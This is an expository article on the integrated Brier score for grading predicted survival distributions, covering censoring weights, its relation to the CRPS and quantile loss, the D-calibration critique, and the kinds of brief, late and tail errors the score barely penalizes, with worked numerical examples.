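# Weaknesses of the integrated Brier score as a measure of whole predicted survival distributions

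## What is a predicted survival distribution, and how does the integrated Brier score grade it?

Survival analysis studies how long it takes for an event to happen. The event was originally death, but the same methods apply to a machine breaking down or a customer cancelling a subscription. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Chen, 2024) gives the example of a coma patient waking up. Many current models predict a whole curve for each person, which gives the probability that the event has not yet happened at each future time. The integrated Brier score (IBS), a standard way to grade such curves, averages the squared error of the predicted probability over time, so lower is better. Critics object that the IBS treats the curve as a collection of separate points, and that two models can therefore score alike when only one of them predicts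 credible distributions.

### One patient's curve

A model gives an invented patient, Anna, an 80% chance of living more than one year from today, a 50% chance of living more than two and a 30% chance of living more than three. These are three points on her survival curve S(t), the predicted probability that the event (here, death) happens after time t. The curve starts at 1 and never rises. Its complement, F(t) = 1 − S(t), is the probability that the event has happened by t.

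The density f(t) is the speed at which the survival curve falls, f(t) = −dS(t)/dt, and the area under the density between two dates is the probability of dying between them. For Anna that probability is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 in the second year and 0.2 in the third. The hazard is the density divided by the probability of surviving to t, h(t) = f(t)/S(t). The equivalent for a whole year is the probability of dying during that year given survival to its start, which is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for the second year and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the third. So as of today, Anna is less likely to die in the third year than in the second, but if she reaches the start of the third year, her risk over the next twelve months will be slightly higher than it was a year earlier. The curve, density and hazard describe the same distribution, and each determines the other two.

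Not every survival model predicts a whole distribution. Haider, Hoehn and colleagues (2018), in *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions*, sort models by what they return. Some return a risk score, which has no unit and only ranks people, with a higher score meaning an earlier expected death. The Cox proportional hazards model, a regression model from 1972 that is still a default choice, produces such a score. Single-time models return a probability, but only for one time point. The Gail model, for instance, estimates a woman's chance of developing breast cancer within five years.

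The Kaplan–Meier curve gives the probability of surviving past each point in time, but for a group rather than an individual. It is calculated by multiplying the running survival probability, at each time when someone dies, by the fraction of those still at risk who survived past that time. Haider and colleagues show a Kaplan–Meier curve for 128 patients with stage-4 stomach cancer that crosses 50% at 11 months. A model that also used age, sex, blood tests and other details gave two of these patients very different curves, with medians of 20.2 and 2.6 months, and each patient died close to the predicted median. Two patients can't prove that the model is accurate, but they illustrate the differences between individuals that a group curve leaves out.

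A full individual curve contains the simpler outputs. Its height at five years is a single-time probability, and its median can serve to rank patients. Nobody can go the other way and rebuild the curve from a rank. (The Cox model does yield full curves once the analyst adds an estimate of the baseline hazard, the part of the hazard that all patients share.)

### Right censoring

Often the true event time is unknown. A study ends after five years with some patients still alive, or a patient moves away after 2.3 years and the researchers lose contact. The record then shows only that the event had not happened by the last follow-up, which gives a lower bound on the event time. Statisticians call this right censoring, and it is common. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (Kim, Lai and Zhang, 2026) compared models on 54 public datasets, where the median share of censored records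 was 57.3% and the highest was 94.4%.

Patient i has an event time Tᵢ and a censoring time Cᵢ. The data contain only the earlier of the two, plus a flag δᵢ that equals 1 if the event came first. Chen points out that discarding the censored records would be a mistake, because those people may have characteristics that make the event less likely. A dataset without them would have too many early deaths.

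### The score when every event time is known

The Brier score at time t is the mean squared difference between the predicted survival probability at t and the actual status at t, which is 1 for a patient who is still event-free and 0 otherwise. For N patients with known characteristics xᵢ,

BS(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ 1(Tᵢ > t) − S(t | xᵢ) ]²

where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. The integrated Brier score averages this from time 0 to a horizon τ, the latest time that counts:

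IBS = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ BS(t) dt

Apart from the cut-off at τ and the division by τ, this is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a general score for forecasts of a number.

The score can be calculated by hand for three patients. The curve above is Anna's, and she dies after two and a half years. Ben, for whom the model predicts worse survival, dies after six months. Carl is still alive after three years. Each cell of the table gives the predicted survival probability, then the patient's actual status, then the squared error.

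| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.8, alive: 0.04 | 0.5, alive: 0.25 | 0.3, dead: 0.09 |
| Ben | 0.6, dead: 0.36 | 0.3, dead: 0.09 | 0.1, dead: 0.01 |
| Carl | 0.9, alive: 0.01 | 0.8, alive: 0.04 | 0.7, alive: 0.09 |
| Brier score (column mean) | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.063 |

If each date represents the year ending on it, the integral is the simple average of the bottom row, so the IBS is 0.109. Real evaluations use a much finer grid. The largest error is Ben's in year 1, when his predicted chance of being alive was 60% but he was already dead. By year 3 his curve has fallen to 0.1 and he adds almost nothing to the score, although the prediction of when he would die has not improved.

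### What counts as a good score

A score of 0.109 means little by itself. One fixed reference is a forecaster who always predicts a 0.5 probability of survival. Every squared error is 0.5² = 0.25, whether or not the patient survives, so the IBS is also 0.25. A model that scores above 0.25 does worse on this measure than that constant forecast.

But 0.25 is too easy to beat. Early in a study nearly everyone is alive, and a forecaster who knows only that can do far better than by predicting 0.5. If a fraction p of the group survives past t and the forecaster gives everyone the probability p, the Brier score at t is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 when p = 0.95. No other single probability for the whole group scores better, and the Kaplan–Meier curve estimates p at every t. The curve is the usual reference because it uses the group's survival and nothing about the individual, so any improvement a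 model makes over it must come from individual information. For Anna, Ben and Carl, the surviving fractions are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, so p(1 − p) is 0.222 each time, and the model's score of 0.109 is about half that.

Real gains are smaller. scikit-survival's *Evaluating Survival Models*, the guide to a widely used Python library, works through data from a German breast cancer study, with the Brier score computed at 1,690 daily time points:

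| Forecast | IBS |
|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.247 |
| Kaplan–Meier | 0.217 |
| Random survival forest | 0.192 |
| Cox model | 0.189 |

The Cox model improves on Kaplan–Meier by 13% and the forest (an average over many decision trees) by just under 12%. The Kaplan–Meier curve here comes from the test patients, which makes the reference score slightly better than it should be. The reference score varies between datasets, so raw scores from different datasets are not comparable. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the percentage improvement over Kaplan–Meier alongside the IBS.

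### Weights for censored patients

The score in this form goes back to Graf and colleagues (1999), in *Assessment and comparison of prognostic classification schemes for survival data*. Glenn Brier had proposed the squared error for weather forecasts in 1950. Graf and colleagues, who complained of an "alarming lack" of accepted standards for judging medical prognoses, wanted a measure of inaccuracy for patient-specific survival probabilities that random censoring would not distort in large samples. Their solution was inverse probability of censoring weighting (IPCW). Let G(t) be the probability that a patient remains uncensored beyond time t, and let tᵢ be the time on record for patient i, whether of death or of last contact. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write the weighted score as

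BS(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ S(t | xᵢ)² · 1(tᵢ ≤ t, δᵢ = 1) / G(tᵢ) + (1 − S(t | xᵢ))² · 1(tᵢ > t) / G(t) ]

The first term covers patients who died by t. Their status is 0, so the squared error is S(t | xᵢ)². The weight is 1/G at the time of death, because observing a patient until death is enough to know their status at t. The second term covers patients still under observation after t. Their status is 1, and the weight is 1/G(t) because they had to remain uncensored until t. A patient who dropped out before t has weight zero at t, but the second term still includes that patient at every time before the dropout.

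The weights correct for early dropouts, whose status is unknown. Leaving them out without adjustment would over-represent early deaths, because a person who dies soon has little time to drop out. Dividing by G gives patients with a known status more weight, so that they also represent those who dropped out. If only half of all patients would still be under observation at a given time, each patient still observed then counts twice.

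Analysts usually estimate G with a Kaplan–Meier curve that counts dropouts as events and deaths as censored observations. Suppose Anna had left the study after 18 months. Only she and Carl were still under observation then, so her dropout lowers the estimate of G from 1 to 1/2. In year 2, Anna has weight 0, Ben (who died while G was still 1) has weight 1, and Carl has weight 2. The Brier score for that year is (0.09 + 2 × 0.04)/3 = 0.057, compared with 0.127 when Anna's fate was known. The year 1 score does not change, and neither does the year 3 score, because Anna and Carl happened to have equal errors in year 3. The IBS falls from 0.109 to 0.086.

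Carl now stands in for Anna, and his curve happened to fit better than hers in year 2, but the model has not improved. Over many patients such accidents cancel out, provided that censoring is unrelated to the event time and to the patients' characteristics. Kim and colleagues state this condition for their use of the score. In the breast cancer figures, the forecast of 0.5 scored 0.247 rather than 0.25 because the weights need not average exactly 1 in a finite sample.

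### Calibration, discrimination and proper scoring

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Haider and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain on each of ten occasions. If the forecaster is calibrated, it should rain on about three of them. Survival predictions for a single time can be checked the same way. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 70% chance of surviving the next year and only 50 do, it is badly calibrated at one year.

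Discrimination is how well the predictions separate people who have the event early from those who have it late. The most common measure is the concordance index, or C-index, which is the share of patient pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who had the event first. It counts only pairs in which it is clear who that was. The C-index depends only on the order of the predictions, so, as Lillelund and colleagues note, a model could predict twice the true survival time for everybody and still have a high C-index.

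The Brier score responds to both discrimination and calibration, which is a large part of its appeal. Steyerberg, Vickers and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the performance of prediction models*, list it as a measure of overall performance, alongside separate measures for discrimination and calibration. This distinction is looser in practice. *MultiSigBERT* (2026), which presents a survival model for cancer patients, describes the IBS as "a global calibration measure". Dening and colleagues reject that reading because they argue that calibration needs its own measure.

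A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. Squared error at a single time is strictly proper. If a patient's true chance of surviving past t is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while a forecast of 0.9 or 0.5 has a worse expected score of 0.25. The C-index, another popular measure, is not proper and can rank a wrong model above the correct one. When some outcomes are censored, whether the IBS remains proper depends on the weights.

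### The score in current use

Lillelund and colleagues surveyed 92 survival-prediction papers from 2023 to 2025, mostly from machine learning and biomedicine. Harrell's C-index, the oldest version of the C-index, was the most common measure, used in 62 papers. The Brier score appeared with censoring weights in 26 papers and without them in 10. Only 9 papers used D-calibration, a test designed for the whole predicted distribution.

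Nearly all the large comparisons of 2026 include the IBS. *SurvICL* (2026), which introduces a general-purpose survival model, uses it as one of four measures on 63 datasets. Dening and colleagues compared ten methods on 49 datasets and used the IBS to grade the finished models and, in one arm of the study, to choose their settings. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, the best model had an average IBS of 0.152 and the Cox model had 0.158, each with a standard error of 0.007.

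## Does the score judge a distribution or only a set of points?

Haider and colleagues raised this objection in 2018, when they argued for D-calibration as a test of whole survival curves. They accept that the IBS covers every point of the curve, but say that it "simply views that distribution as a set of (x, y) points". In an appendix, they explain what is missing by dividing the scale of predicted survival probability into ten equal bands. If the curves are right, a tenth of all patients should die while their own curve is between 0.6 and 0.5, another tenth while it is between 0.5 and 0.4, and so on. D-calibration checks those counts, but the IBS formula has no comparable check.

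The main example in Haider and colleagues' paper is a model that predicts each patient's time of death exactly. Each survival curve stays at 1 until that time and then drops straight to 0. The IBS is 0, the best possible score, yet no patient dies while their predicted survival probability is between 0.6 and 0.5, because no curve takes those values. Haider and colleagues conclude that a good IBS does not guarantee meaningful probabilities.

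They are right that the IBS does not count deaths by band. Whether their conclusion follows depends on which curve gets the best score.

### The curve with the best expected score

Suppose there is no censoring, and let S₀(t) be a patient's true survival curve. At time t the patient is alive with probability S₀, in which case a forecast S has a squared error of (1 − S)². With probability 1 − S₀ the patient is dead and the squared error is S². The expected squared error is therefore

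S₀(1 − S)² + (1 − S₀)S² = S₀(1 − S₀) + (S − S₀)²

Averaging over time gives the expected IBS:

(1/τ) ∫₀^τ S₀(1 − S₀) dt + (1/τ) ∫₀^τ (S − S₀)² dt

The first term comes from uncertainty about the patient's outcome, and no forecast can reduce it. The second is the excess score, the mean squared gap between the predicted curve and the true one. It is zero only if the two curves match up to the horizon.

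If Anna's curve from the previous section (0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 after one, two and three years) is correct, the first term is (0.16 + 0.25 + 0.21)/3 = 0.207. A forecast of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 adds an excess of (0.01 + 0 + 0.01)/3 = 0.007. Any forecast that differs from the true curve at one or more of the three dates has a positive excess.

So all the points on the curve together are enough, because the complete curve determines the whole distribution, including the share of deaths in each band. For example, the probability of dying while the true curve falls continuously from 0.6 to 0.5 is 0.1. The forecast with the best expected IBS therefore meets the requirement of Haider and colleagues without a separate count of the deaths in each band.

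This holds only up to the horizon. If τ is three years, one forecaster can predict that everyone who survives that long is cured, and another that they will all die in the fourth year. Their scores are equal if their curves agree for the first three years.

### The link to the CRPS

With complete data, the IBS differs from the CRPS only in the cut-off at τ and the division by τ. The reason is visible in the definition of the CRPS for a predicted distribution function F and an outcome y:

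CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [ F(z) − 1(y ≤ z) ]² dz

Substituting F = 1 − S turns the expression in brackets into 1(T > t) − S(t), which is the error in the Brier score. Gneiting, a statistician who works on forecast evaluation, says the origins of the CRPS are unclear and lists candidates from 1976, 1977 and 1985.

Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, write the CRPS for a survival time T in two parts:

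∫₀^T F(s)² ds + ∫_T^∞ (1 − F(s))² ds

The CRPS penalizes the predicted probability that the patient is already dead at each time before the death, and that the patient is still alive at each time after it. The derivation of the excess score also applies with τ removed, so the CRPS is strictly proper for survival times with a finite mean.

### The same score as errors in time

The Brier score compares heights of the curve at fixed times, but one can also compare the times at which the curve reaches a fixed height. The quantile at level α is the time by which the patient has a probability α of having died. Anna's 20% quantile is one year and her 50% quantile, the median, is two years.

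The usual score for a predicted quantile q at level α is the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss. If the patient dies at time T, the loss is (1 − α)(q − T) when T is before q and α(T − q) when T is after q. At the median, this is half the absolute error. At the 90% level, a prediction that is a year too late has a loss of 0.1 and one that is a year too early has a loss of 0.9, so the expected loss is lowest when q is the time that the patient has a 10% chance of outliving.

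Jain, Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Isotonic Survival Regression*, show that the IBS adds up these losses over all levels. Their proof spreads each loss over the time between the death and the predicted quantile, at a rate of 1 − α or α per unit of time. It then fixes a moment t and sums over the levels. If the patient is already dead at t, the levels that contribute are those whose predicted time is later than t, which run from F(t) to 1. Their rates add up to

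∫_F¹ (1 − α) dα = ½(1 − F)² = ½S²

If the patient is still alive, the levels from 0 to F(t) contribute, and the sum is ½F² = ½(1 − S)². Both results are half the squared error in the Brier score. Hence

IBS = (2/τ) ∫₀¹ QL(α) dα

where QL(α) is the average quantile loss at level α.

For example, suppose the predicted survival curve falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over four years, and the patient dies after three. The squared errors integrate to 0.5625 before the death and 0.0208 after it, for a total of 0.583. The predicted α-quantile is 4α years, and the quantile loss integrated over all α is 0.292, half of 0.583. Dividing either the total squared error or twice the integrated quantile loss by the four-year horizon gives an IBS of 0.146.

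The IBS therefore also measures how well a model predicts the median, the quartiles and every other quantile. The identity requires all predicted quantiles to lie within the horizon, but many real curves never reach zero. When Jain and colleagues report quantile losses, they leave out any patient for whom one of the compared methods has no quantile at that level.

Because the IBS is an average over levels, gains at some can hide losses at others. Jain and colleagues recalibrated a neural-network version of the Cox model that predicts cancer progression from pathology reports. The IBS barely moved:

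| | Original model | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| IBS | 0.184 | 0.182 |
| Quantile loss, 10% level | 266 | 264 |
| Quantile loss, 50% level | 936 | 950 |
| Quantile loss, 90% level | 580 | 504 |

The loss fell by 13% at the 90% level and rose slightly at the median. The margins of error overlap, so these differences are only tentative.

### A forecaster who knows the time of death

A patient's true survival curve depends on what the forecaster knows. In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) call a forecast ideal relative to some information if it is the distribution of the outcome given that information. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) notes that a forecaster who always issues the overall distribution of outcomes is ideal relative to no information. In survival analysis, that forecaster would give every patient the group's true survival curve, which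 the Kaplan–Meier method estimates.

The perfect model of Haider and colleagues is the other extreme. If the information fixes the date of death, the true curve is a step from 1 to 0 on that date. S₀(1 − S₀) is then zero at every time, so the true curve gets a score of 0. A score that rated a smoother curve better would reward forecasters for expressing doubt they don't have. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, say that encouraging honest forecasts is one of the main reasons to use proper scores.

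Haider and colleagues reply in advance that the world is random, so a meaningful distribution should leave some probability for other dates. For real patients that is surely right. But then the step curve is no longer the truth, and it no longer has the best expected score. The size of the penalty follows from a second formula for the CRPS, given in scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation of a Python library:

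CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. If the forecast puts all its probability on one date, the second term is zero and the score is the distance between that date and the actual date.

Suppose a patient is equally likely to die at any time within a year before or after the predicted date. The step forecast misses by six months on average, so its expected CRPS is 0.5 years. That is 50% worse than the 0.333 years expected for the forecast that reflects this uncertainty, a survival curve that falls in a straight line over the two years.

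The 2020 journal version of the paper moves the perfect model to a footnote. There, Haider and colleagues object that the model is not robust, because its score would be significantly larger if the steps were even slightly misplaced. This overstates the effect, because the penalty is proportional to the error. With a five-year horizon, misplacing the steps by an average of one week raises the IBS from 0 to 0.004. The average error would have to reach 15 months for the model to score as badly as a constant forecast of 0.5.

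### Why the perfect model also passes the band test

The perfect model still seems to fail the count of deaths by band. The failure comes from how the analyst reads the curve where it drops vertically from 1 to 0 at the moment of death. Every patient is in the highest band if the analyst reads the top of the drop, and in the lowest if the analyst reads the bottom. The proof by Haider and colleagues that true curves give even bands does not cover step curves, because it assumes that the curves fall continuously and have no flat stretches.

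Statisticians who evaluate forecasts have a standard treatment for this. They work with the probability integral transform (PIT), the value F(T) of the predicted distribution function at the actual outcome. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) describes it as the most prominent tool for checking calibration on data. Since F = 1 − S, an even spread of F(T) between 0 and 1 is the same requirement as an even spread of the survival probabilities at death. For forecasts with jumps, Gneiting and Ranjan use a randomised version:

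Z = F(T⁻) + V · [ F(T) − F(T⁻) ]

Here F(T⁻) is the value of F just before the outcome, and V is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each patient. Z equals F(T) if F has no jump at T, and is a random point within the jump if there is one. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that Z is evenly spread for every ideal forecast, with or without jumps.

For the perfect model, F(T⁻) = 0 and F(T) = 1, so Z = V. We expect a tenth of the patients to fall in each band, so the model passes.

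This works only if the forecaster has the date exactly right, so the random number alone does not produce the result. If the predicted date is a day early, F is already 1 when the patient dies, so Z = 1, and if it is a day late, F is still 0, so Z = 0. A model that was always a day out would have all its Z values at 0 or 1 and would fail completely, even though its CRPS would be just one day.

Even bands are a weaker requirement than the best expected score. Gneiting and Ranjan illustrate different kinds of calibration with an outcome that is the sum of two independent standard normal variables, a signal μ that some forecasters know and noise that nobody knows. The expected CRPS of each forecast can be calculated exactly:

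| Forecast | Z evenly spread? | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution centred on μ | Yes | 0.564 |
| Equal mixture of that distribution and a copy moved by 1, up or down at random | Yes | 0.632 |
| Overall distribution of outcomes, ignoring μ | Yes | 0.798 |
| Normal distribution centred on −μ | No | 1.390 |

The first forecast is the true distribution given μ, and it has the best score. The second is wrong every time, but its upward and downward errors cancel when all the Z values are pooled, so the error shows up in the score but not in the band count.

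### Two patients and two models

The journal version has a new example against the IBS. Patient Q dies at time 1 and patient G at time 2. One model gives both patients the same curve, which stays at 1 until time 1 and is then 0.5 until time 2. With only two bands, one death falls in each, so the model is D-calibrated. Its IBS is 0.125.

The other model gives each patient a separate curve. It stays at 1 until a sixth of a time unit before that patient's death, is 0.75 until the death and then drops to 0. Both deaths fall in the upper band, so this model is not D-calibrated, but its IBS of 0.00521 is 24 times better. Haider and colleagues argue that a measure of the curves as distributions should give the shared curve the better score.

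Whether it should depends on something that two deaths cannot reveal. Perhaps the patients' characteristics determine when they die, so that everyone like Q dies at time 1 and everyone like G at time 2. Then the individual curves are nearly right. Their only fault is a 25% chance of dying slightly too early, and the shared curve ignores everything that distinguishes the patients. Or perhaps each patient dies at time 1 or time 2 with equal probability, whatever their characteristics. In that case the shared curve is the truth and the other model was lucky. The expected IBS differs accordingly:

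| | Characteristics determine the time of death | Time of death is a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Shared curve | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Individual curves | 0.005 | 0.245 |

The IBS favours the better distribution in both cases, but the band count favours the shared curve both times, even though the individual curves are far closer to the truth in one of them.

Haider and colleagues argue more convincingly that the IBS is hard to interpret. They can tell a patient what it means for a model to be D-calibrated, but it is not clear what an IBS of 0.2 means. The difficulty arises because the expected score is the sum of two terms, and an analyst sees only the total. At a single date, if the true survival probability is 0.7 and the model predicts 0.7, the expected Brier score is 0.21. If the true probability is 0.95 and the model predicts 0.55, it is 0.0475 + 0.16 = 0.2075. The scores are almost the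 same, although the first forecast cannot be improved and the second is wrong by 40 percentage points.

### What remains of the objection

The formula still scores each time separately, so an impossible survival curve can score better than a possible one. Suppose again that Anna's true survival probabilities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. A forecast of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.45 is impossible because it implies that her probability of dying in the third year is −5%. Its excess score is (0 + 0.01 + 0.0225)/3 = 0.011. A forecast of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 is a possible survival curve, but its excess is higher, at 0.04/3 = 0.013. Both forecasts score worse than the true probabilities, which have an excess of 0.

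Most survival models cannot produce a rising curve, but all of them are wrong to some degree, so it matters how the score ranks wrong models. Strict propriety guarantees only that the truth ranks first, and leaves open how two wrong models compare. The IBS ranks them by the squared gap in height between the predicted and true curves and by how long the gap lasts. A curve that is 10 percentage points too high for nine years has the same excess score as one that is 30 points too high for one year, if both are right the rest of the time. Someone who needs a reliable forecast for that one year would not consider them equally good. Another strictly proper score would also rank the truth first, but it could rank these two curves differently.

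Propriety also concerns only expected scores, so a wrong model can beat the true forecast on a finite test set. Suppose every patient has a 0.5 probability of surviving past some date, and one model predicts 0.5 while another predicts 0.6. The second model gets the better Brier score whenever more than 55% of the patients survive. This happens in about 14% of samples of 100 patients and in fewer than one in a thousand samples of 1,000. Even with 1,000 patients, a model that predicts 0.53 would beat the true forecast in about one sample in six.

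## Which errors in a survival curve does the score barely notice?

With complete data, the expected IBS is the sum of what *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* calls the irreducible loss and an excess score, which is the mean squared gap between the predicted and true curves. An error therefore adds little to the score if it moves the curve only slightly or only for a short time, even though some such errors change the predicted distribution a great deal.

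### Two different forecasts with the same score

Suppose time runs from 0 to 1 and the event is equally likely at every moment, so the true distribution function is F₀(u) = u. Forecast A has F(u) = u², which puts the event too late. Forecast B spreads the probability evenly between 0.316 and 0.684 and gives none to any other time.

The irreducible loss is ∫ u(1 − u) du = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, or 0.167. The excess score of A is

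∫₀¹ (u − u²)² du = 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 = 1/30

For B, write a for the starting point 0.316. Before a, the forecast is 0 and the gap is u, and the gap after 1 − a is the mirror image. Between these points the forecast rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. The excess score is

2 ∫₀ᵃ u² du + ∫ₐ¹⁻ᵃ [ (u − a)/(1 − 2a) − u ]² du = 2a³/3 + a²(1 − 2a)/3 = a²/3

This is also 1/30, because a is the square root of 0.1. Both forecasts have an expected IBS of 1/6 + 1/30 = 0.200, but they have little else in common:

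| | Truth | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event in the first tenth of the period | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Event in the first half | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Event in the last tenth | 10% | 19% | 0% |
| Mean time of the event | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Expected IBS | 0.167 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

According to B, events cannot happen at the times when 63% of them do happen. The squared error has no special penalty for this. Predicting 0% when the truth is 5% costs as much as predicting 45% when the truth is 50%. (The log score gives B an infinite penalty, and a count of deaths by decile would also separate the two forecasts.)

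Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves in general that the CRPS gives the same score to forecasts whose distribution functions have the same total squared gap from the truth. The direction of the error makes no difference. The forecast 2u − u² is as much too early as A is too late, and also scores 0.200. A doctor may well think it worse to promise patients too much time than too little, or the reverse, but the IBS penalizes the two errors equally.

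Neither A nor B scores well, however. Both scores are 20% worse than the true curve's, a larger difference than the 13% by which the Cox model beat Kaplan–Meier in the breast cancer data. A Kaplan–Meier curve from a large sample would come close to the true curve here and beat both. So an analyst who compares A and B with that Kaplan–Meier curve will learn that both are wrong, but not that their errors differ so much.

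### Brief errors

A gap of size d that lasts for a share s of the horizon adds s·d² to the score. An error of 5 percentage points throughout a 60-month horizon adds 0.05² = 0.0025. The same error lasting only one month adds 0.0025/60 ≈ 0.00004.

Suppose 5% of patients die on the day of an operation, but a model predicts that they all die at the end of the first month. Its curve is correct after that. Anyone using the model to predict deaths in the first four weeks will expect none instead of 5%, yet the error adds only 0.00004 to the IBS, too little to detect in any realistic evaluation. Even if an error of this size lasted for all 60 months, it would add less than the standard error of 0.007 in the benchmark of Kim and colleagues, although comparing two models on the same patients removes part of that noise.

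Brief errors can also recur throughout the horizon. Suppose again that the true distribution is uniform, this time over a year, and that a forecast splits the probability equally among twelve dates, one in the middle of each month. Its distribution function is a staircase that stays within 1/24 of the true line. The mean squared gap is 1/(12 × 12²) ≈ 0.0006, about a third of one percent of the irreducible loss. The forecast gives the correct probability for each quarter, but its probability for the next week is either 0% or about 8%, when the truth at the start of the year is about 2%.

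Real models can have a similar problem. In *SODEN*, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2020) simulated 10,000 people in two groups with known survival curves. The models they tested included DeepHit, a neural network that predicts a probability for each of a fixed set of time intervals, and SODEN, their own continuous-time model. DeepHit's survival curves fitted well at early times, but its hazards fluctuated wildly at late ones. SODEN's hazards also drifted away from the truth at late times, while its survival curves still seemed to fit. Tang and colleagues call this apparent fit a visual artefact. All survival curves eventually approach zero, so the gap between two of them looks small even when it is large relative to the small proportion of people still alive.

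### Late errors

The squared gap also gives little weight to errors where few patients survive. Suppose 2% of patients survive for five years and 1% survive for six. A model predicts the five-year figure correctly but gives 1.8% for six years, which implies that 90% of five-year survivors live another year, when only half do. This error of 0.008 adds only 0.000064 to the Brier score at year 6. An error of one percentage point in the first year would add 0.0001 to the score at that time.

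For a patient who has already lived five years, the probability of living another year is S(6)/S(5). The true probability is 0.01/0.02 = 50%, but the model predicts 0.018/0.02 = 90%.

The excess at year 6 equals S(5)² × (0.9 − 0.5)², or 0.0004 × 0.16. The squared error from the 40-percentage-point gap is multiplied by the square of the share of patients who reach year 5, which makes it 2,500 times smaller. If the analyst scored the survivors' 90% forecasts directly and averaged the excess over all the original patients, it would be only 50 times smaller.

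Kim and colleagues define a Brier score that avoids this, for use with models that update their predictions as new measurements arrive. For patients still event-free at time t, it compares the predicted probability of surviving a further period Δ, given survival to t, with whether they survived it. In this example, the model's expected score among five-year survivors is 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the true forecast.

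The drawback is a smaller sample. If a study starts with 1,000 patients, about 20 reach year 5. The wrong forecast scores better than the true one only if at least 15 of them survive another year, which has a probability of 2%. If the study starts with 200 patients, about four reach year 5, and the wrong forecast scores better if at least three of them survive another year, which has a probability of 31%.

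### What forecasters have found about tails

Meteorologists who forecast extreme weather have studied the same problem with the CRPS. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, derive the expected score when both the truth and the forecast are Pareto distributions, a family often used for extremes. The simplest limiting case has a constant hazard. If the true mean survival time is one year and the predicted mean is m years, the expected CRPS is

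1 + m/2 − 2m/(1 + m)

The true forecast, m = 1 year, scores 0.5. A forecast of two years scores 0.667, and so does a forecast of four months. The two-year forecast implies that 22% of patients will be alive after three years, and the four-month forecast implies that 0.01% will be, when the true figure is 5%.

Taillardat and colleagues give an example with a slightly heavier tail, and say that a forecaster who doubles the extreme quantiles and one who halves them are indistinguishable because both score about 0.7. This overstates the case, since their formula gives 0.79 for doubling and 0.68 for halving. The forecast that scores the same as the doubled one has a parameter about 0.3 times the true value, not half.

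They also prove that a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution, even if the CRPS gives extra weight to the tail. For example, a forecast could mix 99.9% of the true distribution with 0.1% of another in which people live far longer. Its survival curve never differs from the true one by more than 0.001, so the excess IBS is at most 0.000001. But far enough into the future, almost all of the predicted survivors come from the added 0.1%.

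Changing the score does not solve this. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) extends the result to all proper scoring rules, and *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a set of such rules does no better. Allen and colleagues write that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the truth from a forecast with the wrong tail. Strictly proper scores still favour the truth in expectation, but the margin can be too small for any real test set to reveal. These theorems concern the limit of very long times. The constant-hazard example is more relevant to a survival study with a fixed horizon, because the difference between 22% and 0.01% appears at three years.

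Allen and colleagues propose two checks of the tail. The first is whether the forecast gives the right probability of exceeding a high threshold t. The second is whether it gives the right distribution of the remaining time for those who do. In the example with 2% and 1%, the model passes the first check at year 5 and fails the second.

Neither check is enough alone. A forecast that doubles every late survival probability still gives survivors the correct chance of living another year. Conversely, suppose each patient has their own constant hazard, and the forecaster gives each one a hazard drawn at random from the same population. The predicted share of long-term survivors is right on average, but the people who live longest mostly have low hazards. The forecaster does not know who they are, so the forecasts of their remaining time are too short.

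### Time scale, weights, horizon and grid

An analyst has to decide how much each period counts when averaging an error over time, and this decision can reverse the ranking of two wrong models.

Suppose the true survival probabilities are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 after 1, 6, 30 and 60 months. One model is 10 percentage points too high from month 1 to month 6. Another is 10 points too low from month 30 to month 60. Both are right at all other times. The table gives their excess scores under five ways of averaging:

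| Averaging method | Error in months 1–6 | Error in months 30–60 |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1 to 60, each month counts equally | 0.0008 | 0.0051 |
| Months 1 to 60, on a logarithmic scale | 0.0044 | 0.0017 |
| Months 1 to 60, weighted by deaths | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
| Months 1 to 30, each month counts equally | 0.0017 | 0 |
| Five yearly dates, months 12 to 60 | 0 | 0.0063 |

The logarithmic scale gives every doubling of time the same weight, so the step from one month to two counts as much as the step from 30 to 60. This can make sense for a disease that kills quickly, where an extra month matters more at the start than after several years. Changing the time scale used for averaging changes which model scores better, even though the forecasts stay the same.

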